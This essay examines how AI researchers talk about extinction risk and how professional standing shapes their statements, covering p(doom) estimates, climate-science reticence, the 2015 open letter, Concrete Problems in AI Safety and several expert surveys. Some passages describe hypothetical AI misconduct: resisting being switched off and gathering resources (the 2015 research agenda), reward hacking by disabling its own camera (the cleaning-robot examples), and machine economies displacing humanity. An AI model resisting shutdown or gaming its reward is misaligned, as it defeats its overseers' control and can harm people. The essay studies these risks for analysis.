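# How AI researchers talk about catastrophic risk, and how professional standing shapes what they say

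## Why expert statements about catastrophic AI risk are hard to read

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree publicly about whether AI could kill most of humanity or leave people permanently unable to decide their own future. Some work at frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models. Others hold university posts, and in 2026 a few resigned from the companies and warned the public. They also disagree about one another's motives. Researchers who are worried say that colleagues keep quiet to protect their careers, and those who aren't say that raising the alarm brings money and attention. Outsiders therefore have to judge a risk that is hard to estimate by relying on people who may have reasons to understate or exaggerate it.

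Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm to a large share of humanity, whether or not humanity survives. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. A pandemic that killed two billion people would be catastrophic but not existential if the survivors rebuilt. Permanent control of humanity by machines would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Researchers use the informal name p(doom) for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Published values range from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta) to above 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy).

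Some of the spread in experts' estimates comes from wording. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, estimated about a 50% chance that humanity will have irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about a 20% chance of extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, has said that his own impression of the risk is above 50%, but that his estimate is 10–20% when he considers everything, including the views of colleagues who worry less. Either of Hinton's numbers is a fair answer to "what is your p(doom)?", so a newspaper that prints only one will mislead some readers.

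Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe several ways AI could cause a catastrophe. A developer may misjudge how powerful a system is, or how well its aims match the developer's own, and release something nobody can stop. Harm could also come from many systems together, if companies run entirely by software take over finance, manufacturing and mining, trade with one another, and come to sustain an economy without people. Humans would then have nothing to bargain with, and the machine economy's waste and resource use would make the planet unlivable for them. Critch and Krueger say neither route requires AI that matches humans at everything. Some doubters think present methods will not produce systems that can act so independently. Others accept that such systems are possible but expect developers to notice failures while they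 are small, or see no reason why a machine would acquire aims that conflict with human ones.

### A probability that nobody can count or test

Insurers price fire insurance from records of past fires, but there can be no record of past human extinctions, because nobody would be left to keep it. Critch and Krueger show how little we can learn from counting past events, even about extinction from natural causes. They use Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a chance from few trials, which gives (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s occurrences in n trials. Humanity has survived the last 100 centuries, so s = 0 and n = 100, and the estimated chance of natural extinction in the next century is 1/102, just under 1%. They call this application naive. For a new technology, n = 0 and the formula gives one half, which is useless because it reflects only the lack of data.

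Nobody can safely test a forecast of human extinction by waiting to see what happens. Societies usually correct a premature technology after it has done some damage, but, as Critch and Krueger point out, people cannot learn from an error that ends in their extinction. Survival would not settle the dispute either. If one forecaster puts the risk at 10% and another at 0.01%, they give survival a 90% and a 99.99% chance, so survival would favour the second forecast by a factor of only 1.11. Accidents and the behaviour of systems under test provide partial evidence, but the two forecasters also disagree about how much it bears on extinction.

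The size of the loss also matters, because even a small chance of catastrophe can imply many expected deaths. Suppose the chance is 1%, below the median answer of about 5% in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, and that the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive. The expected deaths are then 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80 million, roughly the toll of the Second World War. By the same reasoning, a policy that lowered the chance from 1% to 0.9% would save 8 million lives in expectation. Writers who also count future generations get far larger numbers.

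Critics object that the 1% is a guess, so the expected death toll is a guess too. A guess of 0.01% yields 800,000 deaths and a guess of 10% yields 800 million, so the result looks like a measurement but contains no more information than the guess did. They add that 80 million deaths could not happen in the example, where either everyone dies or nobody does. Their strongest objection is that if multiplication always decides priorities, anyone who can imagine a large enough loss can claim public money ahead of every ordinary need, however thin the evidence. Defenders answer that engineers multiply in the same way when they assess dams and reactors, and that leaving the risk out of the calculation treats it as zero. That answer works well enough at 1%, which no engineer would call negligible, but it gets weaker as the probability shrinks and the evidence stays thin.

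### Three explanations of what researchers say

The stigma explanation holds that researchers understate their concern because talk of extinction sounds like science fiction and their jobs, funding and influence depend on their professional standing. The economist Timur Kuran calls this kind of behaviour preference falsification. He defines it, in a passage reproduced in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference", where the private preference is what the person would express without social pressure. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), Kuran used the idea to explain why revolutions take everyone by surprise. People who dislike a government hide it while the opposition looks weak, so a slight rise in the opposition's apparent size can bring down a regime that had seemed unshakeable.

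Public statements are a poor guide to private opinion when researchers wait for others to speak first. Suppose ten researchers are all worried about catastrophic risk, and each will say so once a certain number of others have. If those numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the first researcher speaks unprompted, the second follows, and soon all ten have spoken. This is a preference cascade, in which each admission makes the next one easier. But if the second researcher waits for two others instead of one, the first speaks and nobody follows. An observer would then count one worried researcher instead of ten, even though all ten are just as worried as before.

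Social psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for the accompanying state of belief, in which many people hold a view and each wrongly thinks that few others do. In a 1993 study, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton students were less comfortable with drinking on campus than they believed the average student was. This can happen even if nobody is a coward, because each person sees that the others look calm and takes that as evidence of what they think.

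According to the self-interest explanation, researchers or companies instead overstate the risk because alarm brings money, attention or favourable rules. Kuran and Sunstein (1999) describe a mechanism for this in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, although they wrote about chemical scares, not AI. People judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, so each public mention makes the danger seem more plausible and prompts further mentions. Some people join in because they think others are better informed, and some because they would lose approval by dissenting. "Availability entrepreneurs", who may be activists, officials or businesses, try to start this process to advance their own agendas. Risks can be overstated without anyone lying, because charities that exist to reduce a risk hire people who believe in it, and journalists call professors who give striking quotations.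 A company that calls its product dangerously powerful also promotes the product's power, and strict rules may burden its smaller rivals more.

Kuran and Sunstein note that the agendas behind campaigns of alarm may be selfish, altruistic or both, and that the campaigns often do good by forcing debate on problems the public had neglected. People who accuse others of raising alarm to serve an agenda tend to leave out both points. A motive for alarm therefore does not show that the alarm is false. Companies also have clear reasons to play down danger, such as avoiding lawsuits and regulation and reassuring customers.

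The honest-disagreement explanation is that public statements mostly match private beliefs, and that those beliefs differ because people know and assume different things. Modest differences in assumptions can produce very different estimates. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, estimated the risk at about 20%. His inputs included a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade and a somewhat better than even chance that AI or its users would then turn it against humanity at scale. A colleague who puts 10% on each of those two steps gets 1%. Both may be sincere, and neither can prove the other wrong. But honest people also adjust towards their colleagues' views, as Hinton's pair of numbers illustrates, so a hundred similar answers may contain far fewer than a hundred independent judgements.

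### The comparison with climate science

Climate scientists had the same argument earlier, and could check it against measurements. *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (Hansen, 2007) begins with a lawsuit by car manufacturers against California's air regulator. A lawyer asked James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, to name glaciologists who publicly shared his view that the sea was likely to rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. He could not name one on the spot, although he had sensed deep concern in conversation and e-mail. He attributed the silence to scientific reticence, a habit of caution that comes from the scepticism of scientific method and that he thought journals and funders reward. After he published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group. He argued that, whether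 or not alarm had brought money to the field, it did not help the individuals who raised it.

Hansen's best evidence that scientists hold back comes from 1989. He had told Congress that strong man-made warming had begun, and *Science* reported on a meeting whose participants seemed to oppose him. Some of them told the reporter that in a secret ballot most people there would say the greenhouse warming was probably under way, and that it bothered them to hear a scientist tell Congress what they were reluctant to say themselves. They were close to describing their own preference falsification. Hansen conceded, however, that he could not prove scientists were reticent about the ice sheets. Although he spoke candidly, his own estimate was also uncertain. He reached a sea level rise of about five metres this century by assuming that the ice sheets' contribution, one centimetre in the decade from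 2005, would double every ten years, and he said he could not prove the doubling time. BioEd Online reported that other scientists were uncomfortable with what they saw as his impatience with science's inherent caution.

*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) compared forecasts with outcomes. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body that assesses the science for governments, had projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year; between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 mm a year. Temperatures were in the upper part of the projected range. The panel's first report had overestimated both, but its later projections were mostly accurate or too low. Brysse and colleagues called this tendency to underestimate "erring on the side of least drama". Sceptics had accused climate scientists of exaggerating to win funding, but this record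 gives the charge little support.

Brysse and colleagues trace scientists' tendency to understate threats to their values more than to outside pressure. Researchers prize restraint and distrust whatever stirs emotion, and in what the paper calls a "prestige economy" a dramatic claim can damage their reputation among peers. Scientists also risk more criticism for overstating a danger than for understating it. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. A mild late winter prevented it, newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a spokesman said that NASA would issue no further press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which critics had attacked scientists for too little drama. They also argue that politics is not the whole cause, because geologists resisted the idea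 that a meteorite killed the dinosaurs partly because it seemed too sensational, even though no industry had a stake in the question.

A run of low climate forecasts doesn't show why the forecasters erred. Models that leave out a poorly understood process will also run low, and several IPCC authors told the interviewers that leaving out rapid ice loss had been their best judgement at the time. Jonathan Shanklin, a co-discoverer of the Antarctic ozone hole, offered stronger evidence of reticence when he said that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than those in the published reports, but that is one man's impression of his colleagues. The size of the bias is also disputed. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, the Harvard researcher Alexis Berg rejects the idea that the field got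 the pace badly wrong and says that its projections have been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s. The comparison with climate science makes reticence among AI researchers plausible but doesn't establish it, because a p(doom) can't be checked against measurements the way a sea-level forecast can be checked against tide gauges. The pressures also differ, since the fossil fuel industry attacked the scientists who warned about its product, whereas the heads of several AI companies have issued warnings about their own.

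### When discomfort in speaking adds to the danger

Critch and Krueger go further and list impaired discussion among the social conditions that could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe, alongside unsafe races between developers and the displacement of humans from the economy. They reason that people could not learn from such a disaster afterward, so they have to identify it beforehand by talking, and whatever impairs that discussion removes the only available safeguard. They name four things that could impair it. Repeated false alarms may teach people to ignore the subject. The subject may become a marker of political allegiance, as climate change has, and here they cite the work on least drama as evidence that scientists under-report to avoid seeming alarmist. Researchers may stop sharing ideas that they consider too dangerous to spread. The association with films and novels may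 make serious planning look silly. As a remedy, they ask for attention to whether AI researchers feel comfortable stating their views honestly, to one another and to the public, but they give no measurement of how comfortable researchers were in 2020.

The argument does not depend on a high probability of doom, because a field that cannot discuss a mistaken fear will also be slow to dismiss it. Nor does it justify exaggeration, since false alarms are the first problem the report lists. The report also shows how hard such texts are to interpret. Critch and Krueger wrote in 2020 that their primary goal was not to argue that existential risk from AI was likely. Critch has since given a p(doom) of 85% and Krueger one of 75%. They may have held back in 2020 or become more worried since, and the report is consistent with both.

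### What each explanation predicts

Each of the three explanations can be true of different people, but they lead us to expect different evidence from surveys, interviews and resignations.

| Comparison | Stigma | Self-interest | Honest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous answers against named ones | Anonymous answers are more worried | Anonymous answers are less worried | Little difference |
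| People with no job, money or standing at stake against people who have one | Those with no stake are more worried | Those with no stake are less worried | Little difference between people who know the same things |
| What makes statements change | The subject becomes more or less respectable | The rewards for alarm rise or fall | People learn something new or revise an assumption |

Each of these comparisons is flawed. Anonymous surveys suffer from participation bias, meaning that the people who answer differ from those who don't. A questionnaire about extinction may attract people who are worried, or people who want to rebut them. A financial stake can bias a researcher's statements in either direction, depending on whether their income comes from selling AI or from warning about it. People who give up a company salary before they speak have less to lose, but they may have left because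 they were already alarmed, so they are a poor sample of those who stayed. Differences in knowledge are also hard to interpret, because people who find the case for danger persuasive are likely to read more of it. And the same researcher may sound calm in front of a hiring committee and grave in an application to a foundation that funds work on AI safety.

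## Making the subject respectable, 2009 to 2016

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described what he called an intelligence explosion. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better one, which could do the same, until machines far exceeded human abilities. Four decades later the idea was familiar from novels and films, and a few people outside the universities took it seriously. They wrote about it bluntly. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), states that the institute aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe if such an explosion occurred. The blogger Scott Alexander, who became interested around 2007, recalled in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015) that most people told him to come back when somebody besides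 internet crackpots believed it.

### The 2009 panel

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a professional society for AI researchers. In 2008 its president, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, convened a panel to consider AI's long-term future, including what AAAI called the "myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties about it. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both later argued publicly against alarm.

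The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA. The co-chairs' interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), limited the comparison. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their own experiments, after a burst of progress, while AI scientists openly described the pace of their field as somewhat disappointing.

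Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" among the panelists about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" (a popular name for the same event) and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The subgroup on these questions suggested telling the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The interim report doesn't include that explanation or a figure for the likelihood. The panelists still shared the view that more research on verifying how complex systems behave would be valuable, and some wanted work on defining an intelligence explosion and estimating its likelihood.

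Opinion on the panel was less uniform than the summary suggests. According to Alexander's collection, David McAllester, a professor in Chicago, chaired the discussion of long-term control. He had told a newspaper that machines would inevitably learn to build smarter versions of themselves, and that this would be an "incredibly dangerous scenario". Horvitz, whom journalists often quoted as a sceptic, told the US broadcaster NPR that he had mixed feelings about the singularity and that the stakes justified some effort even if the chance was small. "Overall skepticism" may still describe the majority accurately, but it doesn't show that the chair of the discussion disagreed. Newspaper coverage emphasised the worry. A month before the interim report appeared, the *New York Times* ran the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", which the blog post *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…*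 (2009) reproduces.

### The open letter of January 2015

In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for a talk, Bart Selman recalled that in 2009 the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck the panel as too alarmist. Five years later, he saw a change in "a good fraction of AI researchers", mainly because machine perception had started to work. Researchers had spent decades on planning and reasoning methods that relied on some other system to supply sights and sounds, and such systems now existed. Selman also listed unprecedented commercial interest in the field. His account fits the honest-disagreement explanation, since people changed their minds when they learned something new, but it is one man's impression, and the subject was also becoming more respectable in those years.

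From 2 to 4 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run nonprofit concerned with existential risk, held a private conference in Puerto Rico. The institute's open letter that followed, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is only a few paragraphs long. It says that AI is progressing steadily and could help to eradicate disease and poverty. It recommends research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" and says that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter refers only to "potential pitfalls" and does not use the words "risk", "danger", "extinction" or "superintelligence".

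The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) announced the letter on 11 January, when more than 70 people had signed it, and the count eventually passed 11,000. Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky signed, but so did Etzioni and Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory. At least eight of the 25 members of the 2009 panel, including both chairs, are among the prominent signatories. People who disagreed about nearly everything else could sign because the letter asked for research and committed nobody to a probability of catastrophe. A signature is therefore almost no evidence of what the signatory thought about extinction.

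Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) write more frankly in the attached research agenda, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. They start with unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy before turning to systems that might outperform people at most cognitive tasks. Such a system might resist being switched off, they explain, because a machine choosing the best actions for completing a task will tend to avoid anything that stops it from continuing. The system may also gather resources, because these help with almost any task. They argue that the research is justified if the probability of building such systems is non-negligible, just as a modest chance of fire justifies home insurance. They also note that Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived the chain reaction.

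Russell and colleagues rely on quotations when they discuss the intelligence explosion. They take the sentence about superintelligences that "would threaten humanity" from a Stanford study. They also quote the 2009 panel, including its scepticism about an explosion, but they use an ellipsis to cut the words that extended this scepticism to large-scale loss of control, and they end the quotation before the advice to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. The panel did ask for more research, which is the point they use the quotation to support, but the omissions make the profession's earlier view look more favourable to their agenda than it was.

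The press treated the letter as a warning despite its mild wording. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* introduced it as a response to concerns about AI "developing beyond human control". Russell and colleagues complained that people had called their agenda "anti-AI", a label they "vigorously contest". Stop Killer Robots reported that on 15 January Musk announced $10 million in grants for the research the letter called for. The money came after the letter, and many of the signatories already held secure posts, so it is weak evidence that they signed out of self-interest.

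### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng gave the opposition its best-known line in February 2015. He had taught AI at Stanford, built it at Google and become chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. He told an interviewer for Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". In hundreds of years Mars might be crowded and polluted and people might be dying there, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

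Ng's reasons were technical. Translation programs had been trained on far more parallel English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He inferred that humans learn in a very different way and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. In an interview with Fortune (2015), he explained that the successful systems of the day used supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples to map an input to an output. He thought this technique far too narrow to justify talk of superintelligence. He worried instead that machines would displace workers faster than industrialisation had. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) quotes him repeating the Mars line in March 2016 and saying that he had no objection to committees on the subject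 but did not want to sit on one, although he had already done so, according to AAAI's list.

Ng's comparison implies both that dangerous AI was centuries away and that nobody could do anything useful about it yet. The first claim could be true even if the second was false. The podcast host at the Future of Life Institute (2016) replied that if people could solve overpopulation now, and so avoid worrying about it later, it would be strange not to. This did not answer Ng, who doubted that anyone knew how to begin. Ng's remarks about evil and sentience also did not address what Russell and colleagues had written, since a machine need not be evil or sentient to avoid being switched off in order to finish its task.

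Alexander wrote his collection in May 2015 because journalists kept quoting Ng and LeCun as if they spoke for the whole field. He listed ten living researchers, plus Good and Alan Turing, who had made strong statements about an approaching singularity or about extreme risk. The list disproves the claim that no real expert was concerned, but it can't show how many were, because he chose people for their views. Not all of them were alarmed. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, expected machines to surpass people by 2050 and welcomed them as humanity's heirs.

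Two of the statements he collected concern stigma. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, described his belief in a coming singularity as a risk to his place in "the proper scientific circles to which I hope I belong(!)". Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook and of the agenda, reported that senior colleagues who had never shown concern in public were "privately thinking" that the field had to take the issue very seriously. Russell's report fits preference falsification, but it is second-hand, and worried researchers are more likely to confide in someone known to share their concern.

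Alexander thought the two camps mostly agreed. LeCun considered an AI uprising very unlikely and very distant, but still wanted ethics panels and precautions like those geneticists had set up before their techniques were widely used. In Alexander's view, the camps still disagreed about when to start preparing, which depended on whether progress near human level would be slow enough for people to react. LeCun had another reason to dislike dramatic talk. He had written in 2013 that hype had "killed AI" four times in five decades. A researcher who remembered that history might avoid talking about superintelligence to protect the field's funding, even if his own reputation was not at risk.

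### From superintelligence to a cleaning robot

In June 2016 six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published the list of things to work on that Ng had said was missing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) redefined the subject as accidents in machine learning systems, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. The researchers acknowledged that public discussion had dwelt on superintelligent agents with badly specified goals, but argued that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so "can lead to unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision".

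"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) illustrates five problems with a robot that cleans an office. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route across the room (a negative side effect). If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own camera (reward hacking). Its designers cannot check every decision about what to throw away, so it has to learn from few corrections to bin sweet wrappers but keep mobile phones (scalable oversight). It should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket while experimenting with ways to clean (safe exploration), and habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

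The vase example preserves much of the older argument despite the change of scale. A machine whose objective covers only its task gives no weight to anything else, so it will do great damage for a tiny gain. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising a robot for the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the present state of the world and its starting state. But a robot trained that way would resist every change, including those made by people. They suggested instead comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but noted that doing nothing can also cause harm, for example when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box.

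They also looked at limiting a machine's influence over its surroundings. A standard measure called empowerment counts how much information an agent's choice of action can carry about what happens next. A robot that can only press or not press a button has at most one bit of empowerment, even if the button cuts the electricity to a million houses, so the measure doesn't capture the size of the effect. The problem of limiting influence is a technical version of the worry about machines that gain power, and researchers can discuss it without mentioning superintelligence. Their paper mentions resistance to shutdown in brackets, as "an interesting problem in its own right", whereas the 2015 agenda gives it a whole paragraph.

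### Tactic or research programme

The authors said they chose this wording for scientific reasons. Christopher Olah, one of the six, wrote in the announcement that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and that it was essential to ground concerns in real machine learning research (*Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, 2016). The paper gives precision and readiness for experiment as reasons. None of these statements mentions winning acceptance from colleagues, but that proves little because people who soften their language for that purpose seldom say so.

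A sceptic can point out that some of the researchers behind *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* were concerned with more extreme scenarios before they wrote about cleaning robots. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 62-page record of an October 2013 debate about strategy between Dario Amodei, Yudkowsky and others, and dates Amodei's discussion of superintelligence destroying humanity to that year. Amodei was not working in the technology industry at the time. He was the lead author of *Concrete Problems*, and he had taken the scenarios it sets aside seriously for years. A reader who knew him only from its example of a robot breaking a vase would not have guessed this.

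The change was arguably real, because the research changed along with the wording. Much of the long-term research in the 2015 agenda was mathematical logic. One problem was how a system that rewrites itself could prove its successor safe, given that Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what a formal system can prove about systems like itself. The 2016 problems called for experiments on existing learning systems. Amodei defended that choice to an audience interested in long-term risk, where he had no need to play the risk down. According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), he held that the most valuable safety research also helps with present problems and that people can do it like any other machine learning research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later applied the 2016 categories to present problems, matching three of them to real-world cases, and argued that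 existing frameworks neglected some of the difficulties in those cases.

The research programme in the 2016 paper looks genuine, and the wording that suited it also happened to suit a sceptical profession. The 2015 letter looks more like a diplomatic text. Its organisers wanted signatures from people who disagreed, and they got them by moving the disputed material into an attached research agenda. Anyone could read the agenda, so the organisers hid nothing and this was not preference falsification in Kuran's sense. But both texts made it easier for researchers to work on AI safety without saying whether they thought AI might end humanity, and outsiders could no longer infer researchers' views from their work.

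### A poll of AAAI fellows

That left room for dispute about what experts believed. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book arguing that a machine far more intelligent than people could be catastrophic. Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought news coverage of such risks was misleading and set out to show that experts were not worried. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous questionnaire on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are chosen for sustained contributions to the field. It had one question, which AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reproduces. The question used Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41%) replied.

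| Answer | Share | Fellows (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. He added the 54 respondents who chose "more than 25 years" to the 20 who said never, and concluded in *MIT Technology Review* that September that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that the poll question was about a date and never mentioned a threat. Russell had himself chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted him as unconcerned, although he was one of the field's most prominent voices warning about AI. Dafoe and Russell said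 that by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

The poll does support the narrower conclusion that few of the fellows who replied expected superintelligence within 25 years. But the form allowed only one answer and no probabilities, so it didn't record how likely they thought an earlier arrival was. A fellow who gave superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving within 25 years, a 60% chance of arriving later and a 10% chance of never arriving would have ticked "more than 25 years", although most people would consider a 30% chance of such an event within their working lives urgent.

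Dafoe and Russell also argued that Etzioni's results agreed with an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, which Etzioni had dismissed. As Alexander summarised it, researchers in that survey on average gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow within thirty years. Etzioni's 25 years ended in 2041, so somebody who thought human-level AI as likely as not by 2040, and expected superintelligence some years later, would naturally have chosen the third answer in his poll. The two surveys can therefore both be right.

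Dafoe and Russell's reply also overstates its case in places. It cites Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, in which more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Because that figure merges two outcomes, the majority could have included researchers who feared mass unemployment but thought extinction impossible. The figure is therefore weak support for a headline about existential risk. The reply also quips that Etzioni could as easily have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. This has a similar flaw, because Etzioni's survey gave no way to answer "perhaps never" or "I don't know".

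Etzioni was less dismissive than his article. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a horizon of 50 or 100 years, and denied only that it was urgent. Russell did not claim that superintelligence was imminent. They disagreed about whether a danger decades away deserved attention now, and a question about dates could not settle that.

The exchange was also about professional standing. Etzioni's article had quoted an unnamed AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. In a response of 2 November 2016, printed below the reply, Etzioni apologised for the quotation and said that Bostrom had accepted an apology by e-mail. He maintained that his poll provided unique data, and said that time would tell on the rest.

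## Surveys that ask for the probability of extinction

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, the year of Etzioni's poll, and asked them directly about the harm that advanced AI might do. Grace repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly identical questions. The median of about 5% mentioned earlier in connection with expected deaths comes from the 2023 survey.

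### The invitation and the questions

For the first two surveys, Grace's team wrote to researchers who had published at two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 the team added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and wrote to every author whose address it could find, about 20,000 people. This avoids the weakness of Alexander's list, because the researchers were not chosen for their views. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's October 2025 account of the method, the 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Participants receive about $50 for 15 minutes.

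The oldest question about harm concerns high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median probability for the worst outcome was 5% in 2016. Allan Dafoe, who had joined Russell in answering Etzioni, co-wrote the paper. Many respondents shared the 2009 panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion. Half thought the argument for one was probably not broadly correct, while 29% thought it probably was.

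In 2022 Grace added a question about extinction itself. The general version asks for the probability of "future AI advances causing" either "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second version names the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". A third, new in 2023, adds the words "within the next 100 years" to the general version. Each respondent sees one version, chosen at random.

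Grace included disempowerment because she wanted to cover any outcome that would effectively be the end of humanity, even if some people survived. As a result, an answer of 10% could mean a 10% chance of extinction, or a 1% chance of extinction and a 9% chance of permanent disempowerment. She lists this among the survey's weaknesses and thinks that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the total, partly because some respondents wrote in other disasters. Describing the answers in a headline as "the risk of extinction" therefore overstates what respondents said.

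### The answers from December 2024

AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 for the analysis. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which must be an error, because the same page gives 2,778 respondents for 2023. The fullest press account is *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

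The median answer to the general question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, up from 5% and 16.2% in 2023. Across all three versions, which 1,489 people answered, the mean was 18.2%. Of these respondents, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. A Czech report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, also gives a median of 10%, with the mean rounded to 18%.

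The mean is nearly twice the median because a minority gave very high answers. Suppose five researchers answer 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 55%. The median is the middle answer, 10%, and the mean is 18.2%. If the most worried researcher moves from 55% to 95%, the mean rises to 26.2% and the median stays at 10%. A reader who sees only the median cannot tell that a quarter of the survey's respondents gave 25% or more, and one who sees only the mean may not realise that most respondents gave less than the mean. The median better shows what a typical respondent thinks. A decision-maker who has no idea which respondents are right has a reason to prefer the mean, because it gives every answer equal weight.

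The doubling of the median exaggerates the change since 2023. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10%. For example, if 52 of 100 respondents answer 5% or less, 48 answer 10% or more, and the median is 5%, then three people moving from 5% to 10% would double the median but raise the mean by only 0.15 percentage points. Something similar may have happened here, since 51% is barely a majority. The actual mean rose by 2.1 points, a modest increase in concern.

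*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 68% of respondents in 2023 thought high-level machine intelligence was more likely to turn out well than badly. Of these optimists, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Portfolio reports that 34% of the 2024 respondents would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 34% if it developed more slowly and 29% if it kept its present pace. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. More than four in five called the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

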